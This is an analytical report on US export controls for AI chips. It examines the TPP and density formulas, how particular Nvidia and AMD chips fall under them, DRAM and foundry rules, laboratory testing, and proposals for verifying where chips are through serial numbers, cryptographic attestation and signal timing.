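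BIS had particular difficulty with data storage. A commenter asked it to confirm that a separate cabinet of disk drives is not a "component" of a supercomputer. BIS disagreed, but said such equipment was not controlled because it "is not a computer or component of a computer". In the next sentence, BIS wrote that the same equipment "is considered a 'component'" for the purposes of the renumbered paragraph. BIS added wording about parts that go into a server that then goes into a supercomputer, but a company selling disk cabinets could still cite the reply to support either answer.

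## The 2023 formula and the 2026 laboratory test

In October 2023 BIS dropped the limit of 600 gigabytes per second that Nvidia had designed around, so a chip could now need a licence because of its calculation speed alone. BIS also introduced a measure called performance density, which is calculation speed relative to the area of silicon, and this brought some slower chips under the rule. The A800 and H800 now needed a licence for China because Nvidia had not reduced their calculation speed.

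### Speed per square millimetre

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's die, the piece of silicon that carries its circuits. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used the two figures to sort data-centre chips into two classes. Exporters needed a licence to ship chips in the upper class, 3A090.a, to China, and BIS would almost certainly refuse it. BIS described chips in the lower class, 3A090.b, as less powerful but still able to train large AI systems for a well-resourced buyer. Exporters could ship these to China if they notified BIS and it raised no objection within 25 days.

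Goujon and Kleinhans (2023) calculated both figures for various chips in *All In*, an analysis for the research firm Rhodium Group. The table compares four of those chips with the limits and adds Nvidia's A40, with figures calculated the same way from its specifications. Each range excludes its upper end, so a TPP of exactly 4,800 belongs in the top row.

| TPP | Performance density | Class | Example (TPP; density) |
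|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | 3A090.a | Nvidia A100 (4,992; 6.04) |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a | Google TPUv4 (4,400; 7.81) |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | 3A090.b | Nvidia L40 (2,896; 4.76) |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | 3A090.b | Nvidia A40 (2,395; 3.81) |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | Below 3.2 | Neither | Nvidia V100 (2,000; 2.45) |

BIS explained that without a density limit, a buyer could match a restricted chip by buying enough smaller data-centre chips. If Nvidia cut the H100 design into four, each quarter would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the limit of 4,800, and four of them would calculate as fast as one H100. But each piece would also have a quarter of the area, so it would keep the H100's density of 19.45 and stay in 3A090.a. To escape both classes, a designer has to spread the calculation over more silicon. Matching an H100 at a density just under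 3.2 takes about 4,950 square millimetres, or six dies of the H100's size, so buyers can still combine chips but have to pay for much more silicon.

Below 1,600 TPP the density limit doesn't apply, so ten chips of 1,590 TPP would together match an H100 without needing a licence, and there would be no limit on the speed of their links. But in the same document, BIS invited proposals for exempting chips that could work together only in limited numbers. In its example, up to 256 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves, but could exchange data with anything outside the group at no more than 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. That would restrict traffic between groups of chips, which the old limit had barely restricted.

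Officials explained the density limit to reporters less carefully than BIS did in the rule. Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes* quotes one who said it would prevent "chiplet workarounds", in which buyers string chips together. To an engineer, a chiplet is one of several small dies that a manufacturer joins in one package and sells as a single chip. Goujon and Kleinhans use the word this way. The official apparently meant separate chips that a buyer connects later. The article also reports officials saying that the density threshold would capture the A800 and H800. It does, but the threshold isn't needed for either chip because both have a TPP above 4,800.

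The area in the formula includes only logic dies made with "non-planar" transistors, which stand up from the silicon surface instead of lying flat in it. Leading manufacturers adopted them in the early to mid-2010s. The area excludes memory dies and silicon from older processes, probably because BIS wanted to stop manufacturers from lowering a chip's density by adding cheap silicon to the package. A chip made entirely with planar transistors has an applicable area of zero, so calculating its density would mean dividing by zero. This matters little in practice, since Google's first AI chip, which used planar transistors, would have a TPP of only 736.

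Density can put a slower chip under stricter control than a faster one. Nvidia's L4, a small card for running models, has a TPP of about 1,940 on a die of 294 square millimetres. Its density of 6.6 puts it in the stricter category, 3A090.a, while the L40, which is 50 percent faster, is in 3A090.b. This follows from BIS's reasoning. The L4 calculates faster per square millimetre of silicon than the L40, so a buyer who wants to combine many chips should prefer it.

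The two classes also overlap. AMD's MI250 belongs in 3A090.a because of its TPP of 5,792. With a density of 3.76, it also meets one of the tests for 3A090.b, which requires a TPP of at least 1,600 but sets no maximum TPP. BIS dealt with this by barring data-centre chips that meet the 3A090.a thresholds from the notification route. Even specialists had trouble with the ranges. Goujon and Kleinhans mark the H100 as meeting both tests for 3A090.b, although its density is more than three times the maximum allowed, and one of their column headings has a reversed inequality sign. These errors would not have misled an exporter about the H100, which needs a licence anyway.

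### A gaming card above the limit

BIS didn't want to restrict ordinary consumer electronics. Export Compliance Daily reported officials as saying that the rule had a carve-out for chips in gaming, phones, laptops and electric vehicles. The legal text exempts a chip if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres and its TPP is below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card performs 330.3 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of about 5,285. That is 10 percent over the limit, so the exemption doesn't apply and the card falls in 3A090.a. Its die measures 609 square millimetres, so its density is about 8.7.

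The figure of 330.3 trillion is for calculations in which the card keeps its running totals at 16 bits. AI developers usually train with 32-bit totals, because small errors would otherwise build up, and the RTX 4090 runs at half the speed in that mode. Its score would then be about 2,640, and the exemption would cover it. But BIS uses the highest result, so the rule rates this card at twice the speed it reaches in normal training. The H100 has no such gap, because it runs equally fast with either kind of total.

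BIS must have expected the formula to cover some gaming hardware, because it created the notification route under the heading "Consumer-Grade ICs with AI Capabilities" and opened it to non-data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. An exporter with a written purchase order from a Chinese retailer could notify BIS once, wait 25 days and then make several shipments. BIS expected 3,000 notifications a year. In its January 2024 comments, the Semiconductor Industry Association asked for a formal review process and a right of appeal for exporters whom BIS told to apply for a licence instead. Covering the RTX 4090 was therefore a compromise, though officials did little to explain this when they spoke of a carve-out for gaming.

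In December 2023 Nvidia launched the RTX 4090 D for China, with 456 matrix units instead of 512, which reduced the TPP to about 4,710. The card's density is still 7.7, well above 5.92, but a gaming card with a TPP below 4,800 is exempt whatever its density.

### What the formula left out

Nvidia designed the H20 for data centres. It performs 148 trillion dense operations per second at 16 bits, for a TPP of 2,368, and its die of 814 square millimetres gives it a density of 2.9. The TPP is just under the threshold of 2,400 and the density is under 3.2, so the chip was outside both classes. Nvidia achieved the low density by using a die as large as the H100's with far fewer working arithmetic circuits, since BIS counts the area of idle circuits too. The H20 is therefore less than a sixth as fast as the H100 for training, but it reads its memory at 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with the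 H100's 3,350. A model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 can read it at most 48 times a second and an H20 at most 57 times, so the H20 can answer a single user about a fifth faster. BIS's stated reasons for the 2023 limits mostly concerned training, for which the formula works reasonably well. The formula still allowed a chip that was good at running models, although Goujon and Kleinhans had taken the rule as a signal to chip designers not to bother making a high-performance chip for China.

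### Limits drawn around two chips

The rule of 15 January 2026 still requires a licence for AI chips going to China or Macau, but chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial. BIS named the Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X as examples without giving their specifications. The table uses the manufacturers' figures and includes Nvidia's newer B200 for comparison.

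| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Below both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The Federal Register summary of the rule describes the eligible chips as "the Nvidia H200 and its equivalents", but the MI325X has a rated speed nearly a third higher than the H200's. BIS almost certainly chose the limit of 21,000 to include the MI325X. That chip is 0.4 percent below the limit, so raising its top clock speed of 2,100 megahertz by about 9 megahertz would make it ineligible. The H200 is at about three quarters of each limit.

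The rule's definitions make it hard to hide memory traffic inside a package. Suppose a designer put a small connecting chip beside the processor and attached extra memory to that chip. The link between the two chips stays within the package, so it isn't interconnect, and its bandwidth counts as memory bandwidth.

Applicants have to state a chip's interconnect bandwidth, but no value disqualifies the chip. If a chip reaches some of its memory through external links, the maker can count that traffic as interconnect and leave it out of the memory bandwidth subject to the limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second. A chip with 6,000 gigabytes per second of local memory bandwidth and another 1,500 through external links would still be eligible. Officials would see both figures and could refuse the licence, so this gap matters less than it would in a rule that exempted chips automatically.

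### Conditions on supply

The milder policy applies only to exports from the United States. Nvidia and AMD have these chips made at a factory in Taiwan, and an H200 shipped directly from there to Shanghai still faces a presumption of denial. The same chip can qualify if it travels through the United States and a laboratory there tests it.

BIS also capped sales to China in proportion to American sales, but measured the cap in two ways. The preamble, which explains the rule, limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50 percent of its shipments to customers for use in the United States. The binding regulation applies the 50 percent to aggregate TPP instead. The two measures agree for a single model because every unit has the same TPP. If Nvidia has sold 100,000 H200s for use in the United States, it can send 50,000 to China under either measure.

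The results can differ if an application covers several versions. Nvidia also sells a slower card, the H200 NVL, with a TPP of about 13,400. If BIS treated all H200s as one product, domestic sales of 100,000 of the faster version would permit exports of 50,000 of the slower cards by number, or about 59,000 by TPP. But the regulation identifies a chip by its TPP, bandwidths and memory capacity, which suggests BIS would treat the two versions separately. In that case, measuring by TPP would give the same result as counting units. BIS didn't explain why it changed the measure, and an exporter with more than one version should ask BIS before relying on either measure.

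On both measures, the cap stops a manufacturer from designing a chip for China alone, because the cap is 50 percent of American sales and such a chip would have none. The summary also restricts the policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule, but the regulation does not include that condition. A chip launched in 2027 with a TPP of 20,000 would therefore be eligible under the binding text but not under the summary.

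The applicant must also certify that production for China won't divert foundry capacity from similar or more advanced chips for American users. The H200 and the newer B200 are made with the same family of manufacturing processes at TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry. When those production lines are full, a wafer of H200s for China displaces a wafer of other chips. Nvidia can make the certification truthfully if it is selling existing stock or if TSMC has spare capacity. Otherwise it would need to know what TSMC's other customers would have ordered, which TSMC has good reason to keep confidential.

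### What a laboratory can confirm

Before an approved shipment leaves the country, an independent laboratory must check that the chips match the licence application. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in any party to the sale. It confirms the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and the capacity of the memory in the package. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's approval at any time, for any reason, and exporters who use that laboratory then lose access to the milder policy until they find another.

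Laboratory testing addresses a weakness of the earlier system, which relied on the manufacturer's own claims. But TPP is a theoretical peak, so a laboratory can't measure it by timing a program. If a chip's true TPP is 25,000 and the test program reaches 80 percent of that, the result is 20,000, and the chip wrongly appears to be below the 21,000 limit. A better method is to check each part of the calculation. The laboratory can count the working matrix units, measure how many operations one of them completes per clock tick, and find the highest clock speed the chip accepts. This is also the only realistic way to check a chip as close to the limit as the MI325X, because ordinary speed tests vary by more than the 0.4 percent that separates it from the limit.

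The other figures are easier to check. Software can fill the memory and read it back to confirm its capacity. Measured memory bandwidth is usually close to the theoretical value, which the laboratory can also calculate from the width and speed of the connections. To measure interconnect bandwidth, the laboratory has to attach other chips or test equipment, because it can learn little about a port's maximum speed while the port is idle.

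BIS did not specify a method, sample size or margin of error. It also described the required result inconsistently. In one paragraph the laboratory must be able to confirm that the figures are "at or below" those in the application, and in the next it must certify that the stated capabilities are "accurate". A chip that is 10 percent slower than stated meets the first requirement but arguably not the second.

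The regulation requires a review of every shipment, but according to the preamble, the laboratory may test a representative sample of its own choosing instead of every chip. Testing a few chips is enough to show that a manufacturer has misstated a model's speed, because the error would apply to every unit. Sampling is much worse at finding a few wrong chips among many correct ones. If 10 chips in a shipment of 1,000 are of a faster type and the laboratory tests 20 at random, it has about an 18 percent chance of finding any of them. For a 95 percent chance, it would have to test about 260. Reading the model number that each chip reports electronically would be quicker, provided nobody has altered it.

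A test also can't show how later software will change the chip. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast its RTX 3060 gaming card could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally released a test driver that removed the restriction. A chip that a manufacturer had slowed by software to meet the export limits could regain its speed in the same way after leaving the laboratory. The October 2022 rule dealt with this by covering links that were "programmable" to a higher speed. The current formula's instruction to use the highest speed theoretically possible arguably does the same, but the laboratory would need to know that a restriction exists. The H200 poses little such risk because Nvidia sells it at full speed everywhere. A software update that raised the MI325X's top clock speed by half a percent would put it over the limit.

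Most of the remaining conditions concern how the buyer uses the chips, which no laboratory can test in advance. The applicant has to confirm that the chips aren't for military use and describe how the buyer will screen anyone who uses them remotely. It must also list intended remote customers from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. If the buyer rents out computing power, it must not transfer "model weights" trained on the chips to any end user not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS authorises it. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and companies such as DeepSeek publish theirs for anyone to download. On a literal reading, a cloud customer that trained a model on licensed H200s and published its weights would break this condition as soon as an undisclosed user downloaded them.

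The next condition forbids giving military users remote access to "any algorithm trained on the AI commodities". Engineers use algorithms to train models, so the drafters presumably meant the model. If so, a company that offers a public chatbot would have to keep military users out, even though it may know only a user's email address.

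## Technology nodes, memory cells and transistor counts

Controls on finished chips would achieve little if Chinese factories could make the same chips, so BIS also restricts the equipment and help those factories receive. A company that sells etching machines can't calculate the TPP of the chips its customer will make next year, but it usually knows which generation of manufacturing the customer uses. The industry calls each generation a technology node and names it in nanometres. In October 2022 BIS used one of those names, "16/14 nanometers", in a legal definition.

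### A trade name in a legal text

Until about the mid-1990s, a node's name roughly matched a dimension on the chip, such as the length of a transistor's gate, the part that switches the current. Manufacturers then kept cutting the number in the name by about 30 percent per generation, although the dimensions no longer shrank at that rate. The table gives the manufacturers' figures for five processes. Pitch is the distance from the centre of one line to the centre of the next.

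| Process | Transistors | Gate pitch, nm | Narrowest metal pitch, nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 22 nm | Fins | 90 | 80 |
| TSMC 20 nm | Flat | 90 | 64 |
| TSMC 16 nm | Fins | 90 | 64 |
| Samsung 14 nm | Fins | 78 | 64 |
| Intel 14 nm | Fins | 70 | 52 |

None of these distances, nor half of any of them, is 14 or 16 nanometres. TSMC's 16 nm process has the same pitches as its 20 nm process, but TSMC gave it a new name because it replaced flat transistors with non-planar ones shaped like fins. Processes with similar names also differ in transistor density. Intel's 14 nm process fits about 37 million transistors into a square millimetre, and TSMC's 16 nm process fits about 29 million.

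BIS wrote "16/14" because TSMC used 16 and its competitors used 14 for roughly the same generation. Putting such a name into law causes problems because no laboratory can measure it. If a Chinese foundry relabelled its 14 nm process as 17 nm, the chips would stay the same, but a lawyer could argue that the limit no longer covered them.

BIS guarded against this by also covering any logic chip with non-planar transistors, whatever its node. Intel's 22 nm chips fall within the definition despite their name because their transistors have fins, which an analyst can see by slicing a chip and looking at it under an electron microscope. Nearly every process at 16 nm or below uses fins or a later non-planar design, so the transistor test alone covers most of the logic chips that the node limit would.

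In January 2025 BIS added a definition of "16/14 nanometer node". It refers to the node labels in the 2016 edition of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), an industry forecast. The definition gives exporters a document to cite, but that document also identifies nodes by label.

### Layers and half-pitches

The 2022 definition of an advanced chip also covered two kinds of memory. NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off, qualified if it had 128 layers or more. DRAM qualified if its "half-pitch" was 18 nanometres or less. Suppliers needed a licence to send US equipment to a Chinese plant that made any of these chips, and Americans needed one to help such a plant.

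The NAND limit of 128 layers comes close to describing a physical feature of the chip, because manufacturers stack the storage cells in layers that an analyst can count. The limit matched a product that the Chinese company YMTC had announced in 2020. There is still some room for dispute, since a stack also has layers that store nothing and only select cells or even out the structure. A chip with 120 storage layers and 10 others has 130 in all, and it is unclear from the word "layers" which number counts.

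A DRAM chip holds each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor, and a grid of very fine lines connects the capacitors. Half-pitch is half the distance between the centres of neighbouring lines, or about the width of one line if the lines and gaps are equally wide. A chip has no single half-pitch because the grid contains several sets of lines, each with its own pitch. Some select a row of cells, some carry the data, and the strips of silicon underneath form another set. A manufacturer can truthfully name a process after the set with the smallest pitch, even if the others are much wider. Many manufacturers instead sell generations called 1x, 1y and 1z, names that indicate only that the figure is between 10 and 19 nanometres.

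Even with a clear definition, a machine supplier has difficulty knowing what goes on inside a customer's plant. Commenters had asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to identify the plants publicly. BIS supported the idea in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), and on the same day it added more companies to its list of restricted parties.

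### Two sets of DRAM limits in six weeks

The same rule, which BIS released on 2 December 2024, replaced the 18 nm half-pitch with quantities that an analyst can measure. A DRAM chip now counted as advanced if its memory cells were each smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres, or if it stored more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre.

An analyst can check both figures on a finished chip without the manufacturer's cooperation. To find the cell area, the analyst strips off the upper layers, photographs the grid with an electron microscope, measures across a long row of cells in each direction and divides by the number of cells. Density is easier to check because the capacity is public and the analyst only has to dissolve the package and measure the piece of silicon inside. A manufacturer could lower the density by leaving part of the chip empty, but the cells would be the same size and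 would still meet the area test.

BIS said in the January 2025 rule that it took the numbers from the IRDS. The roadmap's cell area follows from the standard layout, in which a cell measures two half-pitches by three. At a half-pitch of 18 nanometres, the cell is 36 by 54 nanometres, with an area of 1,944 square nanometres, or 0.00194 square micrometres. About 514 million such cells fit in a square millimetre. At a density of 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre, cells therefore take up 56 percent of the chip and control circuits take up the rest.

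This conversion introduced a small error and a large one. The small one was in the rounding. One new test applied to memory cells below 0.0019 square micrometres, and the other to densities above 0.288. A chip built to the roadmap's 18 nm specification, which the 2022 text had covered, would have met neither test, because its cell area would have been 0.00194 square micrometres and its density exactly 0.288.

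The larger error was to treat the roadmap's cell as a real one. Within six weeks, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded from production data that the IRDS figure came from "a theoretical model, rather than actual, physical characteristics of DRAM memory". The chips that manufacturers sold as 18 nm had larger cells, so BIS raised the area limit to 0.0026 square micrometres and lowered the density limit to 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre. In the roadmap's ideal layout, a cell of that area would have a half-pitch of nearly 21 nanometres.

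BIS referred to "DRAM produced by the relevant foundries" without naming a company or product. The most likely candidate is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM manufacturer. In early 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a memory module and found CXMT chips that each stored 16 gigabits on about 67 square millimetres. It classed the chips as 16 nm.

| | Cell area, square micrometres | Density, gigabits per square millimetre |
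|---|---|---|
| IRDS model of an 18 nm chip | 0.00194 | 0.288 |
| Limit of December 2024 | Below 0.0019 | Above 0.288 |
| CXMT's 16-gigabit chip | About 0.0020 | 0.239 |
| Limit of January 2025 | Below 0.0026 | Above 0.20 |

If TechInsights was right, the 2022 definition covered this chip, the December limits did not, and the January limits covered it again. TechInsights also found that the cell was about 20 percent smaller than in CXMT's previous generation. That puts the older cell at roughly 0.0025 square micrometres, just under the January limit of 0.0026, so BIS may well have chosen that limit with both generations in mind.

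The episode meets both conditions for a miscommunication, because the December text conflicted with how manufacturers build DRAM and BIS itself wrote that the new figures were what it had "intended to capture". The harm was probably slight, since exporters had to comply with the December definition for only a month, from 31 December until the corrected one applied to them on 31 January. A measured limit also made the mistake easy to find, because anyone with a microscope could compare the number with a chip. Under the old wording, a supplier and an official could have disagreed about "18 nm half-pitch" for years without either being provably wrong.

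Besides making corrections, the January change extended the control to chips with more than 3,000 through-silicon vias, the vertical wires that connect stacked chips. BIS presented this third test, too, as a clarification of what it had meant in 2022, but half-pitch is unrelated to the number of vertical wires. The test was aimed at high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of DRAM that sit beside the processor in most AI chips. BIS also changed "gigabytes" to "gigabits" in a note to the definition. A byte is eight bits, so an exporter who had used gigabytes would have calculated a density of 0.03 for the CXMT chip.

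The December rule's control on HBM worked better as a definition. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) divided a stack's memory bandwidth by its area and set the limit at 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, so that a buyer couldn't get around it by using more, smaller stacks. BIS checked the limit against real products and stated that every HBM stack then in production exceeded it. The control also covered any DRAM above the limit, whether or not it conformed to the industry's HBM standard, so selling a stack under a different name did not exempt it.

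### What a foundry can't see

Chinese companies can also design a chip themselves and order it from a foundry abroad. The foundry must decide whether the chip falls under 3A090, which depends on the chip's TPP. But the foundry receives the design as a file of shapes to print, layer by layer. The file doesn't label the arithmetic units or give the clock speed the customer will use. BIS acknowledged that performance is hard to judge from such a file, and that a contract may forbid the foundry to analyse it.

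Packaging adds another problem. Many foundries ship unpackaged silicon to an outsourced assembly and test company (OSAT), which may put several dies and some HBM into one package. A foundry could correctly calculate that a die has a TPP of 1,500, below every limit, without knowing that the customer plans to sell four such dies as a single chip with a TPP of 6,000.

In October 2023 BIS gave foundries a rule of thumb that an order for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM was a "red flag", which they had to resolve before shipping. BIS later found that chips with fewer transistors could also reach the 3A090 limits, and that customers could order dies with just under 50 billion transistors. The threshold was a poor estimate from the start, because Google had already publicly reported 22 billion transistors for its TPUv4, which uses HBM and belongs in the stricter class, 3A090.a.

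BIS wrote that the risk of customers misstating their chips "is not hypothetical" but gave no example. A prominent recent case involved the Chinese chip designer Sophgo. In October 2024, news outlets reported that TSMC had stopped supplying the company after analysts found a die matching Sophgo's order in an AI processor from Huawei, which is under US sanctions. BIS added Sophgo to its list of restricted parties the same week it issued the new foundry rule.

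### Guilty until someone attests

The January 2025 rule reversed the burden of proof. When a foundry or OSAT exports a logic chip made at the 16/14 nm node or below, or with non-planar transistors, BIS presumes that the chip is a 3A090.a item and that its maker designed or marketed it for data centres. The data-centre presumption removes the exemption for gaming and other consumer chips.

The node's name causes little trouble in this setting. BIS chose it because a foundry can verify it immediately, having named the process and knowing which production line it used. The name is a much weaker test when an outsider has to judge a Chinese plant.

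A foundry or OSAT can overcome the presumption based on who designed the chip or how many transistors it has. BIS published a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Boeing, and also accepted "authorized" designers, which have their headquarters in Taiwan or certain mostly allied countries and let the foundry report on them to BIS. If the foundry packages the chip itself outside China and the other arms-embargoed countries, it can attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. An OSAT on a list of 24 approved companies can attest to the same thing. An attestation here is a statement for which a company takes legal responsibility, not the cryptographic kind that a chip produces.

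BIS presented all this as a response to public requests. Commenters on its earlier rules had asked for more detailed guidance on how to confirm that a chip is below the limits, and a foundry that faces penalties for honest mistakes has good reason to want a clear test. But they had asked how to check a customer's claim. The new rule instead set a presumption against the customer, which gave foundries certainty but also a good deal of extra work.

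### A count that nobody counts

The attestation requires only an estimate of the number of transistors. BIS defined the "approximated transistor count" of a die as its area multiplied by the number of transistors that *can* be fabricated per square millimetre at that node. The foundry adds up the results for all the dies in the package. The next table uses commonly published densities for TSMC's processes.

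| Process | Transistors, million per square millimetre | Silicon area at 30 billion transistors, square millimetres |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC 16 nm | 29 | 1,034 |
| TSMC 7 nm | 91 | 330 |
| TSMC 5 nm | 138 | 217 |

A lithography machine can print at most about 858 square millimetres in one exposure, which is too small an area for an ordinary single die at 16 nm to reach the transistor limit. At 5 nm, a die about a quarter the size of the H100's reaches it.

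The formula usually overstates the transistor count, because no design fills every square millimetre as tightly as the process allows. This overcount helps BIS. For example, the TPUv4, a 7 nm chip of about 563 square millimetres, has a legal count of 51 billion transistors instead of Google's 22 billion. With the true figure, a foundry could have attested that the chip was below 30 billion.

"Can be fabricated" is still imprecise, because each node offers several kinds of circuit. The A100, also a 7 nm chip, has about 66 million transistors per square millimetre, while the table gives 91 million. For a 400-square-millimetre die, these densities give 26 billion and 36 billion transistors, which are on opposite sides of the limit. The higher figure fits the wording better, but a foundry would want BIS to confirm it.

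Some controlled chips also fall below 30 billion transistors. A quarter of the H100 design would count as about 28 billion, although its performance density puts it in 3A090.a. An attestation only removes the presumption, so a foundry that knew the chip's performance density would still need a licence, while one that didn't could ship it. BIS considered it "very unlikely" that a package below the limit would be an advanced AI chip. That assumption seems fair for most designs but is least reliable when a designer sets out to exploit it.

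The limit rises over time for packages without HBM, presumably because ordinary chips gain transistors with each generation. In its explanation, BIS gives a limit of 35 billion transistors for exports "completed in 2027" and 40 billion for those completed "in 2029 or thereafter", but doesn't mention 2028. Under a literal reading, the limit would drop back to 30 billion for that year. BIS almost certainly meant the 35 billion to cover both 2027 and 2028.

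### What the industry objected to

The Semiconductor Industry Association's most convincing point, in comments filed in March 2025, was that the rule requires an attestation too early. If the designer is neither approved nor authorized, the foundry needs the OSAT's attestation before it ships the wafers, but the attestation concerns the "final packaged IC", which doesn't exist until the OSAT has received the wafers and packaged them. The OSAT can only attest to what it plans to build, and it needs technical details from the foundry to do so. BIS had said the two companies could verify the transistor count by communicating with each other, but it seems to have overlooked the order in which they would have to exchange information. BIS appears to have misunderstood how chips move through production, though it could fix the problem by accepting a statement about the planned package.

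The association also asked BIS to exclude "dummy" transistors, which have no electrical function and are added so that etching and polishing affect the whole surface evenly. The request makes sense if the limit applies to a real count. Under BIS's formula, dummy transistors make no difference, because an empty square millimetre counts as much as a full one. Either the association wanted a deduction from the formula, or its engineers had read "transistor count" in the ordinary sense. That misreading would be understandable, because BIS put the formula in a separate note.

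Other requests concerned chips that nobody would use for AI. On a multi-project wafer, several customers share the cost of making prototypes, often with only a few hundred dies of each design. The association wanted BIS to exempt these prototypes or let the foundry attest to the transistor count of each die, with a possible cap of 600 dies or 10 wafers per customer. It asked for the same treatment for test chips that a foundry makes to check its own processes, and for a general exemption for chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors. It was willing to limit that exemption to chips without HBM or similar connections between dies, which would have addressed BIS's worry that customers might later combine small dies.

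The association also noticed that BIS would allow companies that only test chips onto the OSAT list. A tester can measure whether a chip works, but the association said that only the company that assembles a package can validate its transistor count.

### From the chip to its designer

After 13 April 2026, a company was going to have to apply for approval as an authorized designer and could then use the status for only 180 days. On 7 April, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to 31 December, partly because the bureau needed more time to process applications.

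The November 2026 rule on remote access then narrowed the attestations. According to the National Law Review, a foundry or OSAT can no longer use the transistor count to overcome the presumption if the designer or its ultimate parent is in one of three groups of restricted countries or one of the five countries that the rule newly controls, which include Malaysia and Singapore. The designer itself must generally be approved or authorized. BIS also began to require a licence for 3A090.a chips shipped to any destination if a foundry or OSAT ships them for a designer that is neither approved nor authorized. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes the target as Chinese-designed chips from foreign foundries.

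The change makes the law less accurate about hardware. BIS doesn't allow companies with Chinese headquarters or parents to be approved or authorized designers. Unless BIS has changed those conditions, a foundry must therefore treat a small Chinese camera chip with 2 billion transistors as a data-centre AI processor because its transistors have fins, even though any engineer could tell the two apart. BIS has probably accepted this knowingly, because a customer can misstate what it will do with a die more easily than an established company can hide who owns it. Designers can still use shell companies to get around the new test, so foundries now have to check both a designer's location and its ultimate parent.

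The rules also hurt companies far from China. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), Israeli designers of advanced chips can't become authorized because Israel isn't an eligible country, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

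## Serial numbers, signed identities and the location of chips

Even a correctly classified chip with a valid licence can end up in the wrong country. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a 2024 survey, listed this as an unsolved problem because there was no way to know where a chip was or who owned it after export. US lawmakers now want companies to "track" chips, but shipping clerks and security engineers use that word differently. A clerk tracks a server by writing down its serial number. An engineer may instead get evidence from the chip itself, by sending it a challenge that no other chip could answer and timing the reply.

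### What a serial number shows

Nvidia sells some chips directly to users, but many pass through a server builder such as Super Micro or Dell, then perhaps a distributor and a reseller. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest that auditors pick chips at random and trace them through invoices, shipping documents and warehouse logs. They rate this method's effectiveness as low because people can forge documents, and they expect it to catch only smugglers of low to moderate sophistication.

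Inspectors can also visit a data centre and compare the serial numbers there with a list, but BIS often lacks a current list for that building. Licence applications and export filings show how many chips a company has shipped over time, not how many are in a building today. The general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs, but BIS does require them, along with reports twice a year, from foreign data centres it has approved in advance under a special programme.

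A check of labels can miss smuggled servers, as a US prosecution illustrates. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to a congressional committee's statement in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Avellar and Grunewald, summarising the indictment, write that all three were affiliated with Super Micro, one of them as an executive. Prosecutors allege that inspectors saw non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers after the real servers had gone to China.

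If the allegation is true, every number the inspectors read could have matched their list. Reading a label confirms that the number is in the room, but the inspector has to assume that a working chip is there too. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the equipment runs and to look for signs of tampering on the labels. They add that serial numbers would work better as a first screen, followed by a cryptographic check of the chip's identity while it is powered on.

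### How a chip proves its identity

Engineers call such a proof an "attestation". Unlike a foundry's attestation, it comes from the chip itself, and anyone with the right data can check it.

The process starts with two keys, which are long, mathematically linked numbers. The chip stores its private key in a protected part of its circuits and never outputs it. Anyone may have the public key, which is enough to check a signature made with the private key but not to make one. The manufacturer then signs a certificate, a short file stating that this public key belongs to one of its genuine chips.

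To test the chip later, an auditor's computer, called the verifier, sends it a new random number, called a challenge. The chip uses its private key to calculate a signature for that number and returns the signature with its certificate. The verifier checks the certificate with the manufacturer's public key and the signature with the chip's public key. If both are valid, the chip that holds this private key has answered since the challenge was sent. A recording of last month's answer would fail because it was calculated for a different number. *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, partly the work of GeoComply, a company that sells location checks, describes the same sequence for AI chips.

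Nvidia's H100 and H200 already support attestation, mainly so that cloud customers can confirm that they are using a genuine chip with unaltered built-in software. According to the *Confidential compute attestation guide* from the cloud company io.net, the check contacts Nvidia's servers for reference data, takes 45 to 60 seconds the first time and may fail if a firewall blocks the connection. A data centre that keeps its machines off the internet for security would need another arrangement.

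A valid signature shows that a particular chip is working, but not who bought it or where it is. To find the buyer, the auditor needs a record linking the chip's signing key to a serial number and a sale. Attestation therefore makes the clerk's records more useful but does not replace them.

### From delay to distance

Engineers can estimate a chip's location from the time it takes to answer, because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre, signals travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the challenge and times the reply:

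maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

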